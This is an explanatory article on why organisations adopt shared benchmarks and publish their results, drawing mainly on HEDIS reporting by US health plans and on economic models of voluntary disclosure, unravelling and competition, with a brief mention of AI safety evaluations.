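# What drives organisations to adopt shared benchmarks and publish their results

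## What does an organisation decide when it joins a shared benchmark?

A shared benchmark is a common test, or a set of measures with common rules, that several organisations can use to assess themselves and compare results. Hospitals, health insurers, chip makers and AI developers all have such benchmarks. Sometimes a government or a customer compels an organisation to take part, but often the organisation can decide whether to join and, separately, whether to publish its results. Most research on these choices comes from American healthcare, where insurers have had a common set of quality measures since the 1990s.

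Joining a shared benchmark usually involves three decisions. Adoption means using the benchmark, even if nobody outside the organisation learns the result. Submission means giving the results to the body that runs the benchmark. Publication means making the results public under the organisation's name, and it counts as voluntary disclosure where no law or contract requires it. Adoption takes staff time and data systems, but it helps the organisation learn where it stands. Publication requires almost nothing more once the scores exist, but it exposes the organisation to reactions from customers, rivals and journalists. A reason for refusing to adopt a benchmark may therefore not be a reason for refusing to publish results, and a study that treats the decisions as one can easily attribute a reason to the wrong decision.

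### HEDIS, and how a plan can stop halfway

The clearest case is HEDIS, the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set, a standard set of quality measures for US health plans run by the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA). According to Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives*, two trade associations of the managed care industry founded NCQA in 1979, and it declared itself independent in 1990, with money from a foundation, insurers and purchasers. Its early work covered health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that typically pay only for care from doctors and hospitals under contract with them. Patients find it hard to judge whether such a plan gives good medical care, and a second opinion from outside the plan costs them extra.

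The review *Navigating performance measures for ambulatory antimicrobial stewardship* counts more than 90 measures now in HEDIS, across six areas. Many are simple proportions. NCQA's *Breast Cancer Screening (BCS-E)* defines one as the percentage of people aged 40 to 74 with a recommendation for routine screening who had a mammogram. Another is the share of children who have had all the recommended vaccines. A third, used in the 1990s, was the share of heart attack patients who received a beta-blocker, a drug that lowers the risk of a second attack.

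*Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues, 2002) describes how a health plan calculated such a number in the late 1990s. For mammography, the plan drew a sample of women aged 52 to 69 who had been members for at least a year, then searched its payment and radiology files for a mammogram in the previous two years. It could exclude women for whom the test made no sense, such as those who had had both breasts removed. The score was the share of eligible women who had received the test, so 300 women out of 400 would give 75 per cent. If the files showed no mammogram, the plan could also check the patients' medical charts, and plans that did so usually scored higher. Two plans giving identical care could therefore report different scores, depending on how thoroughly each had searched its records.

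Each health plan collects its own data. NCQA began to require audits in 1998, according to Jin, and before that neither consumers nor researchers could tell which figures had been audited. NCQA gathers the results, partly for other bodies. Its *Data Submission Details* lists the federal agency that runs Medicare (the public insurance for older Americans), state agencies, and the office that manages health insurance for federal employees. NCQA also sells plan-level results through a database called Quality Compass, whose users include employers and other purchasers, consultants, the media and the health plans themselves. In the 1990s a single purchase cost between $800 and $3,000, which employers were more likely to pay than patients. Patients mostly saw the figures in magazine rankings.

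A managed care plan can decide, within limits, how far to take part in a shared benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues interviewed 24 such plans around 2000. Jin reports that all of them used the NCQA measures for internal quality control, and that they named comparison with competitors as the biggest advantage. A plan can get all or much of that benefit without publishing anything.

Many plans also submitted results without publishing them. The Commonwealth Fund's *Health Plan Quality Data* (2003), which summarises a study by Joseph Thompson and colleagues, covers 493 plans that sent NCQA their 1997 results on women's health. About 40 per cent of them restricted public access to at least one result. McCormick and colleagues found that 161 of the 329 HMOs that had published in 1997 stopped in 1998. Just over half of those that stopped still sent their scores to NCQA. The expense of collecting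 data probably doesn't explain why these plans stopped publishing, because they had already collected it. It may well explain why others dropped out altogether.

NCQA still treats publishing results as a separate decision from submitting them. According to its *MY 2024 Public Reporting Conditions Letter*, sent to plans before they submitted data for 2024, each submission carries an attestation on which the plan marks "Yes" or "No" to public reporting. If a plan without accreditation marks "No", NCQA uses its figures only in aggregate, to compute the benchmarks against which other plans are compared. It also lists the plan as "No Data Reported" in its public ratings, so readers can see that the plan's results are missing. NCQA leaves such a plan off the list, however, if it has fewer than 15,000 members and is not seeking accreditation.

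Accreditation, NCQA's separate review of how a plan is managed, can remove a plan's choice about whether to publish. Some employers and states ask for it. Until the late 1990s a plan could keep its HEDIS scores private and still hold accreditation, but according to the Commonwealth Fund summary, NCQA made publication a condition from 1999. Under NCQA's *2026 Health Plan Ratings Methodology* (2026), a plan with accreditation based on its HEDIS and patient-survey results gets a public rating even if it marks "No" to publication. Such a plan in effect agreed to publication when it signed the accreditation contract. Rated plans also now have less to gain from selective reporting, or publishing only good results, because a measure they choose not to report scores zero.

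These rule changes affect how the older studies should be read. Margaret O'Kane, NCQA's president at the time, answered McCormick and colleagues by calling their data old and the pattern of low scorers ceasing to publish an observation "last valid in 1998". She had an institution to defend, but her point about dates is fair. The HMO studies show what insurers did when they could refuse publication with few consequences, and many plans now face different terms. NCQA's *HEDIS Measurement Year 2026* reports that more than 90 per cent of the nation's health plans use HEDIS, but "use" may mean only that they have adopted it, not that they publish their results.

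### The same decisions elsewhere

American hospitals can join a registry without making their results public. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* describes a stroke registry, run by the American Heart Association, in which more than 2,000 hospitals record their cases and receive awards for following quality measures. In August 2019, about two decades after it began, the registry announced a voluntary programme for making results public. In heart care, *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology* found that one third of 1,747 eligible hospitals had joined a comparable public programme. The hospitals were eligible because they already took part in the registries, so the rest had declined only to publish their results.

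The counterpart in computing is MLPerf, a suite of tests that measures how fast computer systems train and run machine-learning models. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it, and chip makers and other companies choose whether to enter each round.

Published AI safety evaluations are a third case. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully or resists misuse. The developer may report the results in a system card (the document it releases with the model), share them only with an outside evaluator, or keep them private. The three decisions apply reasonably well here, but the benchmark is not always shared. Two developers can each publish a safety evaluation but run different tests, so readers can't compare the results.

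### Ownership, competition and market position

Ownership covers who has a claim on the surplus and whether the organisation stands alone or belongs to a chain. Investors have that claim in a for-profit organisation, a government has it in a public one, and nobody outside the organisation has it in a non-profit. In a chain, it can be unclear who makes the decision. US states license HMOs separately, so Jin counts each branch of a national company as its own HMO. NCQA staff told her that applications came from the individual plans and never from a headquarters on behalf of several. That is some reason to treat the branch as the decision maker, though head office could still have influenced the decision informally.

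Competition is harder to measure. Even the simplest measure, the number of rivals, depends on how the market is defined. Jin uses counties because an HMO often serves only part of a metropolitan area, and its rivals elsewhere in the area may not matter to a given customer. She counts an average of 5.47 HMOs per county in 1998. Weighting the counties by population raises the average to 10.73, because more HMOs operate in populous counties. The weighted average is closer to what a typical resident faced.

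A count of rivals also ignores their size, and for that economists use market concentration, the degree to which a few organisations hold most of the market. The usual index squares each organisation's percentage share and adds up the results. Take a market with three insurers:

| Market shares (%) | Sum of squares | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 1,111 + 1,111 + 1,111 | about 3,333 |
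| 50, 30, 20 | 2,500 + 900 + 400 | 3,800 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 6,400 + 100 + 100 | 6,600 |

A monopoly would score 10,000. Each insurer in the table has two rivals, but few people would call the last market as competitive as the others. Jin could not compute this index for each county because her data did not show how many members each HMO had there. Her results are therefore about the number of competitors, and the results of a study that uses concentration may differ from hers without either being wrong.

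Market position covers an organisation's size within its market, how its measured quality compares with its rivals', and whether it leads the market or challenges the leader. These need not go together. For example, a small health plan can have the best scores in its county while the dominant plan has mediocre scores and many customers who never look at them.

### Why joiners are hard to compare with the rest

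Organisations that join a benchmark differ from those that stay out in many ways at once, and any of these differences may be the reason they joined. This selection problem affects all the evidence on voluntary benchmarks. If non-profit insurers published more often than for-profit ones, for example, the cause might be something other than the profit motive. In Jin's data, the HMOs that disclosed were larger, older, more often part of a chain, and more likely to serve populous areas with higher incomes. In the late 1990s about 30 per cent of HMOs took part in the public release of HEDIS results, but those plans covered roughly half of all HMO patients.

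In the study by McCormick and colleagues, investor-owned plans that had published in 1997 were 5.7 times as likely as non-profit ones to withdraw the next year, and 3.4 times as likely to be in the lowest third for quality. Within each ownership group, the lowest-scoring plans withdrew more often than the highest-scoring ones, so the researchers concluded that poor quality drove the withdrawals more than profit status itself.

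That conclusion seems too strong for the 1997 group. The comparison shows that quality mattered among plans with the same type of owner. Showing that ownership did not matter would require comparing investor-owned and non-profit plans of the same quality, which the published figures do not do. Among investor-owned plans, those in the lowest third withdrew 1.5 times as often as those in the highest third; among non-profits the ratio was 2.2, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 10.4. Even if every investor-owned plan had been in the lowest third and every non-profit in the highest, a quality effect of around two to one would have produced an ownership gap of around two to one, well short of the observed 5.7. Something else associated with investor ownership, such as the profit motive or chain membership, probably contributed. Among the plans that had published in 1998, the ownership gap was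 only 1.3, too small to distinguish from chance.

It is also hard to tell whether competition affects an HMO's decision to disclose. Jin adjusts for costs, incomes, health risks and state laws, and for average disclosure rates she compares each county with itself as HMOs enter and leave. She still warns against reading her results as cause and effect. Plans that disclose might prefer to move into areas with few rivals, which would make disclosure more common there even if competition had no influence on anyone's decision.

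Plans that published everything had better scores than plans that restricted access, with mammography rates of 73 per cent against 68 per cent. The Commonwealth Fund summary calls public reporting the "single largest determinant of variation in performance", which implies that reporting caused the difference, but a comparison from one year cannot show whether it did. It is at least as likely that the plans published because their scores were good.

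Thompson and colleagues could make that comparison only because the restricted plans had submitted their scores, which researchers could see even though they were withheld from the public. Of the 630 companies running managed care plans in 1998, only 333 submitted anything. McCormick and colleagues partly filled this gap by using a plan's last published score in place of the one it later withheld. Neither method works for a plan that had never submitted or published a score.

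## Why would an organisation publish its results without being made to?

An organisation may publish even a mediocre result if buyers would otherwise assume the worst and pay it less than the result deserves. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed this argument. It predicts that the best organisations publish first, which makes silence look worse, until nearly everyone publishes. Economists call this unravelling.

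### How silence unravels

Grossman gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. He may leave the label blank or print something vague, such as "at least six", but he cannot lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label suggests an empty box. The seller can foresee this, so he prints the true number.

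Grossman thought the result fairly obvious when many sellers compete, because good sellers want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist. Buyers need only consider what kind of seller would gain from a blank label, even if they have no past experience of the seller.

Suppose a market has many health plans, whose quality scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and each buyer pays $1 for every point of quality she expects. Each plan knows its own score and can publish it for free. If every plan stays silent, buyers expect average quality and pay $50, so any plan that scores above 50 gains by publishing. Once those plans publish, the silent ones score between 0 and 50. Buyers then pay $25 for a silent plan, and every plan above 25 gains by publishing. The price of a silent plan falls to $12.50 in the next round and is below 10 cents after ten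 rounds. Only a plan with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing. The rounds need not take any time, because a buyer can work through all of them in her head.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to reveal everything that matters to the purchase. If markets worked this way, a law that compelled disclosure would add little to a law against lying.

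### What a disclosure cost changes

However, publishing may cost something. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) extended the argument to markets with any number of firms. In its model, when disclosure is costly, organisations below a threshold quality gain more by staying silent.

Suppose publishing costs a plan $10 per customer. While buyers pay $50 to silent plans, only those scoring above 60 gain by publishing. The silent plans then average 30, which brings the dividing line down to 40. It falls next to 30, then to 25, and settles where a plan does equally well either way:

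t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

The left side is what a plan with score t keeps if it publishes. The right side is what buyers pay a silent plan, which is the average score of the silent plans. A plan that scores 30 keeps $20 by publishing and would get $10 by staying silent, so it publishes. A plan that scores 15 would keep only $5 by publishing, so it stays silent.

Jin lists what this simple theory predicts. A higher cost discourages publication. In the example, a cost of $25 per customer puts the threshold at 50. Publication becomes more attractive when buyers care more about quality, and if they paid $2 for each point, the threshold would fall to 10. Publication is also more attractive when buyers are less certain about quality. If they already knew that every plan scored between 40 and 60, no plan would publish at a cost of $10, because even the best could raise its price by only $10. The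 theory also predicts that the number of rivals makes no difference. Jin calls this surprising, and it no longer holds in models where rivals react to each other.

Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces too much disclosure. In the example, each plan would receive $50 if none published. With the threshold at 20, buyers still pay $50 on average, but four plans in five spend $10 on publishing, so the average plan keeps $42. The good plans gain at the expense of the bad ones, and the average $8 spent on publishing brings no overall benefit. Jovanovic would have the government subsidise sales without disclosure, and he found no support for mandatory disclosure. He warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. The example is also limited because each plan's quality is fixed, so publication cannot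 prompt any plan to improve.

In the 1990s an HMO paid NCQA $10,000 to apply for accreditation and, according to Jin, spent between $20,000 and $90,000 preparing for the review. NCQA charged nothing for taking part in HEDIS. Yet 36 per cent of HMOs had applied for accreditation by the end of 1998, while only 30 per cent or so released HEDIS results. If fees had been the main obstacle, HEDIS should have attracted more HMOs than accreditation did. The comparison is rough, because HEDIS data cost money to collect and some employers asked for accreditation, but the behaviour of the plans that withheld scores they had already submitted also suggests that fees were not the main obstacle.

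### What buyers have to know

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that a result exists, understand it, care about it and draw the right inference when a plan doesn't publish. If buyers fail to do any of these, some plans may not publish, and how many depends on which of these buyers fail to do.

Some buyers don't understand the scores or don't care about them. Suppose 30 per cent of buyers pay $50 to every plan, whatever it publishes. If publishing is free, this changes nothing, because the other 70 per cent still pay more for a good score and less for silence. If publishing costs $10, a plan has fewer buyers from whom it can recover that cost, and the threshold score for publishing rises from 20 to about 28.6. If 80 per cent of buyers ignored the scores, no plan would publish. This group could be large in health insurance. Jin cites research in which consumers responded to overall ratings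 of health plans but not to detailed quality measures.

Now suppose that all buyers respond to published scores, but 30 per cent take silence to mean average quality. They pay a silent plan $50, while the other 70 per cent pay it the true average of the silent plans. The threshold is then:

t − 10 = 0.7 × t/2 + 0.3 × 50 = 0.35t + 15, so t is about 38.5

Nearly twice as many plans withhold their scores as when every buyer interprets silence correctly. Plans scoring below about 23 would withhold them even if publishing were free, so buyers who misread silence can stop the unravelling by themselves. Buyers who are indifferent to the scores can stop it only if publishing is also costly.

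Finally, buyers may not know whether a silent plan has a result to publish. Suppose half the plans, good and bad alike, have never calculated a score, and buyers cannot tell which half. A plan with a poor score can then pass for one that has no score, so silence counts against it much less. Even if publishing is free and buyers are perfectly rational, plans with scores below about 41 stay silent.

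| Buyers in the example | Threshold if publishing is free | Threshold if it costs $10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All read silence correctly | 0 | 20 |
| 30% ignore the scores | 0 | about 28.6 |
| 30% take silence to mean average quality | about 23.1 | about 38.5 |
| Cannot tell which half of the plans have no score | about 41.4 | about 51.8 |

Milgrom's model assumes that buyers can in effect check a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. He suggested relaxing that assumption but did not pursue it. It was false for HMOs in the late 1990s, when many submitted nothing to NCQA. Even with a "No Data Reported" label, buyers can't tell whether a plan has any results. A rating body can go further by assigning an imputed score to an organisation that did not report.

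Milgrom worked out that when buyers can absorb only some of the data, the salesman shows them his best results. Suppose a health plan scores 90, 80, 70, 40 and 20 on five measures, and buyers will read only two. The plan publishes the 90 and the 80. A sceptical buyer concludes that the other three are no higher than 80, but she cannot distinguish this plan from one whose other scores are 79, 78 and 77. Selective reporting can therefore happen even when buyers are sceptical. It could happen with HEDIS, since few people are likely to read every measure in it.

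Buyers must also be able to check what a seller tells them. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can easily verify this, partly because "best" is vague. When checking is too expensive, he suggests that a seller can guarantee an outcome instead, like a lawyer who charges much less if he loses the case. A shared benchmark makes checking easier because it fixes what a score means, although buyers must still take an unaudited score on trust.

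An organisation may benefit from hiding even a good score when buyers don't know how bad the whole industry is. Jin takes an example from Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in which a cigarette maker may not disclose that its brand is less addictive than its rivals', because the news would remind smokers that cigarettes are addictive and reduce demand for all of them.

### Do people read silence correctly?

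*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it to another player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. If unravelling worked perfectly, receivers would treat silence as a 1, and senders with any higher number would reveal it.

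Senders instead revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. When the researchers asked players about their beliefs, senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Senders were therefore exploiting the lenient guesses they expected, not simply failing to follow the logic of the game. Receivers' guesses also matched their own stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged silent senders rather than guessed carelessly.

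Jin and colleagues found that receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. People who regularly learn what was withheld may therefore become more sceptical. Customers of a health plan seldom get that chance, because a plan that withholds a score rarely reveals it later. An employer who compares many plans every year is better placed to learn, so the finding probably applies more to individual customers than to professional purchasers.

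*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied salad dressings before and after a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory. According to Jin's summary, many dressings had no label before the law, and those labelled voluntarily were relatively low in fat. The study also found that the fattiest dressings lost market share once every bottle carried a label. This is hard to reconcile with complete unravelling, in which shoppers would already have assumed the worst of an unlabelled bottle. But it does not prove that shoppers misjudged unlabelled bottles. If labelling cost enough that only makers of lower-fat dressings found it worthwhile, even a perfectly rational shopper could not have told the fattiest unlabelled dressing from one with slightly too much fat to be worth labelling.

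The other study, Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), examined restaurants in Los Angeles County, which gave them a grade card after each hygiene inspection. Some municipalities required restaurants to display the card, and others let them choose. Hygiene improved substantially under both rules, and the difference between them was statistically detectable but economically minimal.

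The restaurants fit the theory much better than the dressings did, perhaps because diners could know that an inspected restaurant had a grade, grades are easy to understand, and a card costs almost nothing to put in a window. Still, better hygiene is only indirect evidence that owners felt compelled to display their grades, and the inspections themselves may have contributed to it. The example with fixed quality leaves out this kind of improvement. A restaurant with a poor grade could clean its kitchen instead of hiding the card, so the money spent on disclosure need not be wasted.

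### Copying peers and looking legitimate

Sociologists have offered an explanation that depends much less on an organisation's own score. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) attributes the growing resemblance between organisations in the same field to pressure from governments and other powerful outsiders, copying among organisations that are unsure what works, and the shared training and professional networks of the people who run them. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as a proper member of its field, whether or not it performs any better. On this view, a hospital might join a quality registry because respected hospitals have joined, or because a funder expects it to.

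This explanation is easy to confuse with unravelling, because under both, each new participant makes staying out less comfortable. In the example with a $10 cost, the price that a silent plan can get falls from $50 to $10 as more plans publish. Participation could rise along the same curve if plans were merely copying their neighbours. The explanations can be told apart by looking at who joins early, who joins late and what they do afterwards.

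If unravelling happens in stages, as buyers gradually revise their view of organisations that don't publish, the scores of new publishers should fall over time. In the example, plans scoring above 60 publish first, then those between 40 and 60, then those between 30 and 40, while those below 20 never publish. If organisations are seeking legitimacy, the early adopters should be those with a practical use for the benchmark. Later adopters should join because their peers have, largely regardless of their own needs or scores, and even the weakest should eventually join if their absence begins to look odd. Late adopters may also change little about how they work, since they can gain approval just by taking part.

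James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, tested the sociological prediction with survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals. They studied total quality management, a set of methods for finding and correcting faults in routine work, which hospitals borrowed from industry. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own circumstances and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to take up the standard version and gained legitimacy instead.

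The later hospitals gained legitimacy but not efficiency, which favours the sociological explanation. If they had copied the standard version simply because others had shown that it worked best, one would expect them to have become more efficient too. However, late adopters may also have been hospitals with less to gain from any version. The study can't show whether the best performers moved first, as unravelling would require, because it compares how hospitals used the programme, not the scores they could have published.

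The result also applies more readily to adopting a benchmark than to publishing the scores. A hospital could adopt total quality management half-heartedly and still look modern, because the programme produced no number that the public could compare with another hospital's. Similarly, a hospital that joins a registry without publishing its results can advertise its membership and keep a poor score to itself. If taking part means publishing, an organisation with bad results has to weigh the approval it would gain against the customers it might lose. The HMOs that stopped publishing in 1998 but kept sending their scores to NCQA may have made that calculation.

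## Does competition lead more organisations to publish?

Competition can encourage or discourage publication, depending on what an organisation gains by differing from its rivals. The simple unravelling argument predicts no effect, but *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) points out that it assumes competing sellers do not react to each other. Health plans competing for the same employers and patients probably do react, and theory then makes no single prediction about the effect of competition.

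### When one publisher is enough

Suppose two health plans, A and B, share a market, and each can publish its scores or withhold them. Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B stays silent | B publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stays silent | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 6 |
| A publishes | A earns 6, B earns 4 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If neither A nor B publishes, buyers see little difference between them and choose mostly on price, so each earns only 2. If only A publishes, it can charge more to buyers who care about quality, while B sells to people who want a cheap plan, and both earn more than 2. If B publishes too, the two compete for the same quality-minded buyers and both pay the cost of publishing, so each earns 3.

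A's best choice therefore depends on B's. If B stays silent, A earns 6 by publishing and 2 by staying silent. If B publishes, A earns 3 by publishing and 4 by staying silent. The same is true for B. The market settles with exactly one publisher, because if both plans were silent, either could gain 4 by publishing, and if both published, either could gain 1 by stopping.

The example doesn't determine which plan will be the only one to publish. Each would rather be the publisher, because the publisher gets 6 and the other plan gets 4. If they have to decide at the same time, without knowing what the other will do, the balanced strategy is for each to publish with 80 per cent probability, so both publish 64 per cent of the time. A single publisher is more likely when plans can watch each other and change course, as HMOs could from one year to the next.

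Economists call decisions like these strategic substitutes, because publishing becomes less attractive when a rival publishes. If it becomes more attractive instead, the decisions are strategic complements. For example, suppose a plan that publishes alone earns 1 while its silent rival earns 3, and each earns 4 if both publish. Neither plan wants to publish alone, but each wants to publish if the other does, so either both publish or both stay silent.

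### How rivals change the reward for publishing

Jin describes three ways in which competition could matter. In one, the first health plan to publish has to teach buyers what the scores mean, which makes publishing easier for its rivals. No plan wants to do this work for its competitors' benefit, so publication should start late in crowded markets, and plans there may publish less. Once one plan publishes, others should be more likely to follow. Jin had some reason to take this seriously, because in separate work from 2002 she found that a good rating raised a plan's share of Medicare customers but also helped other HMOs in the same market.

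Publishing good quality can also reduce price competition. If two plans that publish nothing look identical, buyers take the cheaper one, and the plans undercut each other until neither makes a profit. One of them can escape by improving its care and publishing the result, provided the higher price it can charge covers the cost. Stronger price competition would then lead to more publication. Jin doubted that this described HMOs well, because even HMOs that publish nothing differ visibly in their locations and doctors, which makes price competition less extreme. The argument also depends on publishers being able to distinguish themselves by small differences in quality, but over 60 per cent of accreditation applicants received full accreditation, and *U.S. News & World Report* sorted plans into no more than five categories.

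If buyers can see only rough differences among publishers, a plan may set itself apart mainly by publishing at all. The first plan to publish gains a lot, while the tenth gains much less because nine others already publish. Crowded markets should therefore get their first publisher early, but they need not be more likely to reach universal publication. As in the two-plan example, decisions should become substitutes as the number of rivals grows. This reasoning gives no definite prediction about the average share of plans that publish.

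### Publishing and prices

*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) showed that competition can prevent full disclosure even when publishing is free. In an earlier version of the model, two firms know each other's quality. Buyers don't know either firm's quality, and they differ in how much they would pay for it. The better firm always publishes, while the other publishes only if its quality is in a middle range.

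Suppose two plans score 90 and 88. If the second plan publishes its score, buyers see that the plans are nearly equal, and price competition removes most of the profit. If it doesn't publish, buyers rate it much lower, but it can still sell profitably to people who care more about price than quality. A plan may therefore withhold a good score. Board concluded that a law requiring disclosure could benefit buyers by increasing competition, at the expense of the firms' profits.

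Publication can raise prices as well as lower them. In a model by Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues (2025), buyers start without knowing which of two firms is better, and a third party decides how much to tell them. More precise information makes the products look more different, so the firms can raise their prices. Buyers do best if nobody publishes the ranking, because what they save on price outweighs the loss from sometimes choosing the worse product. The two models predict different prices largely because buyers start with different beliefs. Publication intensifies price competition when it shows that rivals are similar and weakens it when it shows that they differ.

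*Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009) compares two competing firms with a cartel that sells both products. The products differ in quality, which everyone values, and in something like flavour, on which tastes vary. Each firm learns its own quality and can pay to publish it. In the model, the cartel always publishes more on average, even though a competing firm has the advantage of ignoring the sales that its good news takes from the other firm.

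The model's equations show why. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and a buyer values a product by 1 less if its flavour is the furthest from her favourite. Suppose buyers rate the two products equally, and publishing would raise their rating of one by 0.3. A competing firm can raise its price by only 0.1, because its rival cuts its own price to keep customers. The firm's market share grows from 50 to 55 per cent, and its profit rises by 0.105. The cartel has no rival to undercut it, so it raises both prices and gains about 0.161. If publishing costs 0.13, only the cartel publishes.

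Levin and colleagues also found that both the cartel and the competing firms publish more than is best for society as a whole, but less than is best for buyers. So markets can produce too much disclosure, as Jovanovic concluded, even when buyers want more of it. If firms instead had to commit to a disclosure policy before learning their quality, they would publish too little for society as well.

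Guo and Zhao's *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* (2009) likewise found that competing firms reveal less than a monopolist, and that a firm that moves first reveals less than it would if both moved together. But Levin and colleagues describe a model by Stivers (2004) in which more firms, or fiercer competition between them, lead to more disclosure. Stivers's model adapts an earlier one in which outsiders can't be sure that a firm has any information to disclose, and it makes different assumptions about buyers' tastes.

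One firm's disclosure can also reduce its rivals' incentive to disclose for reasons that have little to do with customers. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled firms that disclose more to avoid stricter regulation. In many cases, they can prevent it only if some firms disclose more than others. Each firm would then prefer its rivals to do the disclosing, and self-regulation may fail because too many firms wait for someone else to do it.

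### What health plans did

Jin tested her predictions on 4,722 yearly observations of 901 American HMOs between 1991 and 1998. The share of HMOs that had applied for NCQA accreditation rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 1998, while HEDIS publication showed no clear trend between 1996 and 1998.

Jin then compared counties, after allowing for differences in costs and demand. In counties with more HMOs, the first application for accreditation tended to come sooner and at least one plan was more likely to apply, but it was less likely that every plan would. Each additional HMO in a county was associated with a fall of 0.75 percentage points in the share of plans applying. HEDIS publication followed a similar pattern. Jin concluded that plans were using disclosure to set themselves apart from rivals that did not disclose. Disclosure should have started later in crowded markets if the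 cost of educating buyers had been decisive, and a larger share of plans there should have published if plans had mainly been competing through published quality.

Some of this pattern would appear even if HMOs ignored each other, so part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose each HMO has a 36 per cent chance of applying, whatever its rivals do. In a county with two HMOs, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one applies and a 13 per cent chance that both do. In a county with ten, at least one almost certainly applies, and there is practically no chance that all ten do. The first application will also usually come earlier in a county with ten HMOs than in one with two, because more HMOs could make it.

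The fall in the average share is more informative, since having more HMOs would not by itself produce it. But the fall is modest, as seven more HMOs in a county would be associated with a drop of about five percentage points. It may also partly reflect which plans moved in, because newcomers could be less inclined to apply even if existing plans behaved as before.

Jin's analysis of individual plans addresses some of these problems. Among plans that had not yet applied for accreditation, having one more competitor was associated with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of applying at any given time. The estimate for HEDIS publication was also negative, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance once she allowed for differences between states.

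### Separating a reaction from a shared cause

In the raw data, competing HMOs tended to make similar decisions about accreditation and, to a lesser extent, about HEDIS. One plan's disclosure may have encouraged others to follow. But the plans also served many of the same employers and faced the same state laws, so they might have made similar choices independently.

To separate these explanations, Jin used the rivals' sister plans, which belong to the same parent company but operate elsewhere. For example, PacifiCare's California plan competed with Kaiser plans in northern and southern California, and Kaiser also had plans on the East Coast, in the Midwest and in the Northwest. Sister plans tend to make similar disclosure decisions, so the distant Kaiser plans' decisions help predict those of Kaiser's California plans. Californian employers and laws, however, should have little effect on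 the distant plans. If PacifiCare's decisions are still related to those of the distant plans, PacifiCare is probably reacting to its local Kaiser rivals.

In crowded markets, accreditation decisions were substitutes, meaning that an HMO was less likely to seek accreditation if its rivals did. In less crowded markets, they appeared to be weak complements, with an HMO slightly more likely to seek accreditation if its rivals did, but this estimate was imprecise. Jin's central estimates put the switch from complements to substitutes at about four competitors, and the average HMO faced about ten in 1998. HEDIS decisions were also substitutes, and more strongly so as the number of rivals grew.

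The method assumes that each plan makes its own decision, that local conditions in distant areas are unrelated, and that buyers learn nothing from plans they cannot join. The second assumption could fail because large employers such as Xerox required or requested accreditation, and an employer with staff in several regions might influence both a plan and its rivals' distant sister plans. But that influence should make their decisions more alike, so it can't easily explain why decisions diverged in crowded markets. Another weakness is that, when studying the timing of applications, Jin used the sister plans' decisions as a direct stand-in for the rivals' own, because she knew of no satisfactory way to use them as a full statistical correction.

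Jin warns that the link between competition and disclosure is only a correlation. That warning still applies, because the sister-plan method addresses how plans react to rivals' choices, not why some markets have more rivals. She also notes that HMO customers have other sources of information, so a lower disclosure rate does not necessarily mean that competition leaves them less informed.

Rivals in other industries do not always behave like HMOs in crowded markets. Jin cites a study by William Vogt (1999), which found that hospitals were more likely to acquire MRI scanners if their competitors did. A scanner is useful to a hospital whatever its neighbours do, but publishing a score may lose much of its value once every rival has published one.

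### Size, age and chains

The plans that disclosed differed from the average HMO in other ways:

| Average | All HMOs, 1991–98 | Accreditation applicants, 1991–98 | HEDIS publishers, 1996–98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 90,312 | 173,944 | 184,992 |
| Age in years | 10.3 | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| Share in a national chain other than Blue Cross Blue Shield | 49% | 63% | 60% |

Size probably matters because some disclosure costs are similar for every plan. A plan with 20,000 members that spent $30,000 on accreditation, the lowest total in Jin's range, would pay $1.50 per member. At the highest total, $100,000, the average applicant would still pay less than 60 cents per member. But a plan may also grow because it disclosed good results. Jin reduced this problem by using each plan's enrolment from an earlier period, and her other results held when she left enrolment out.

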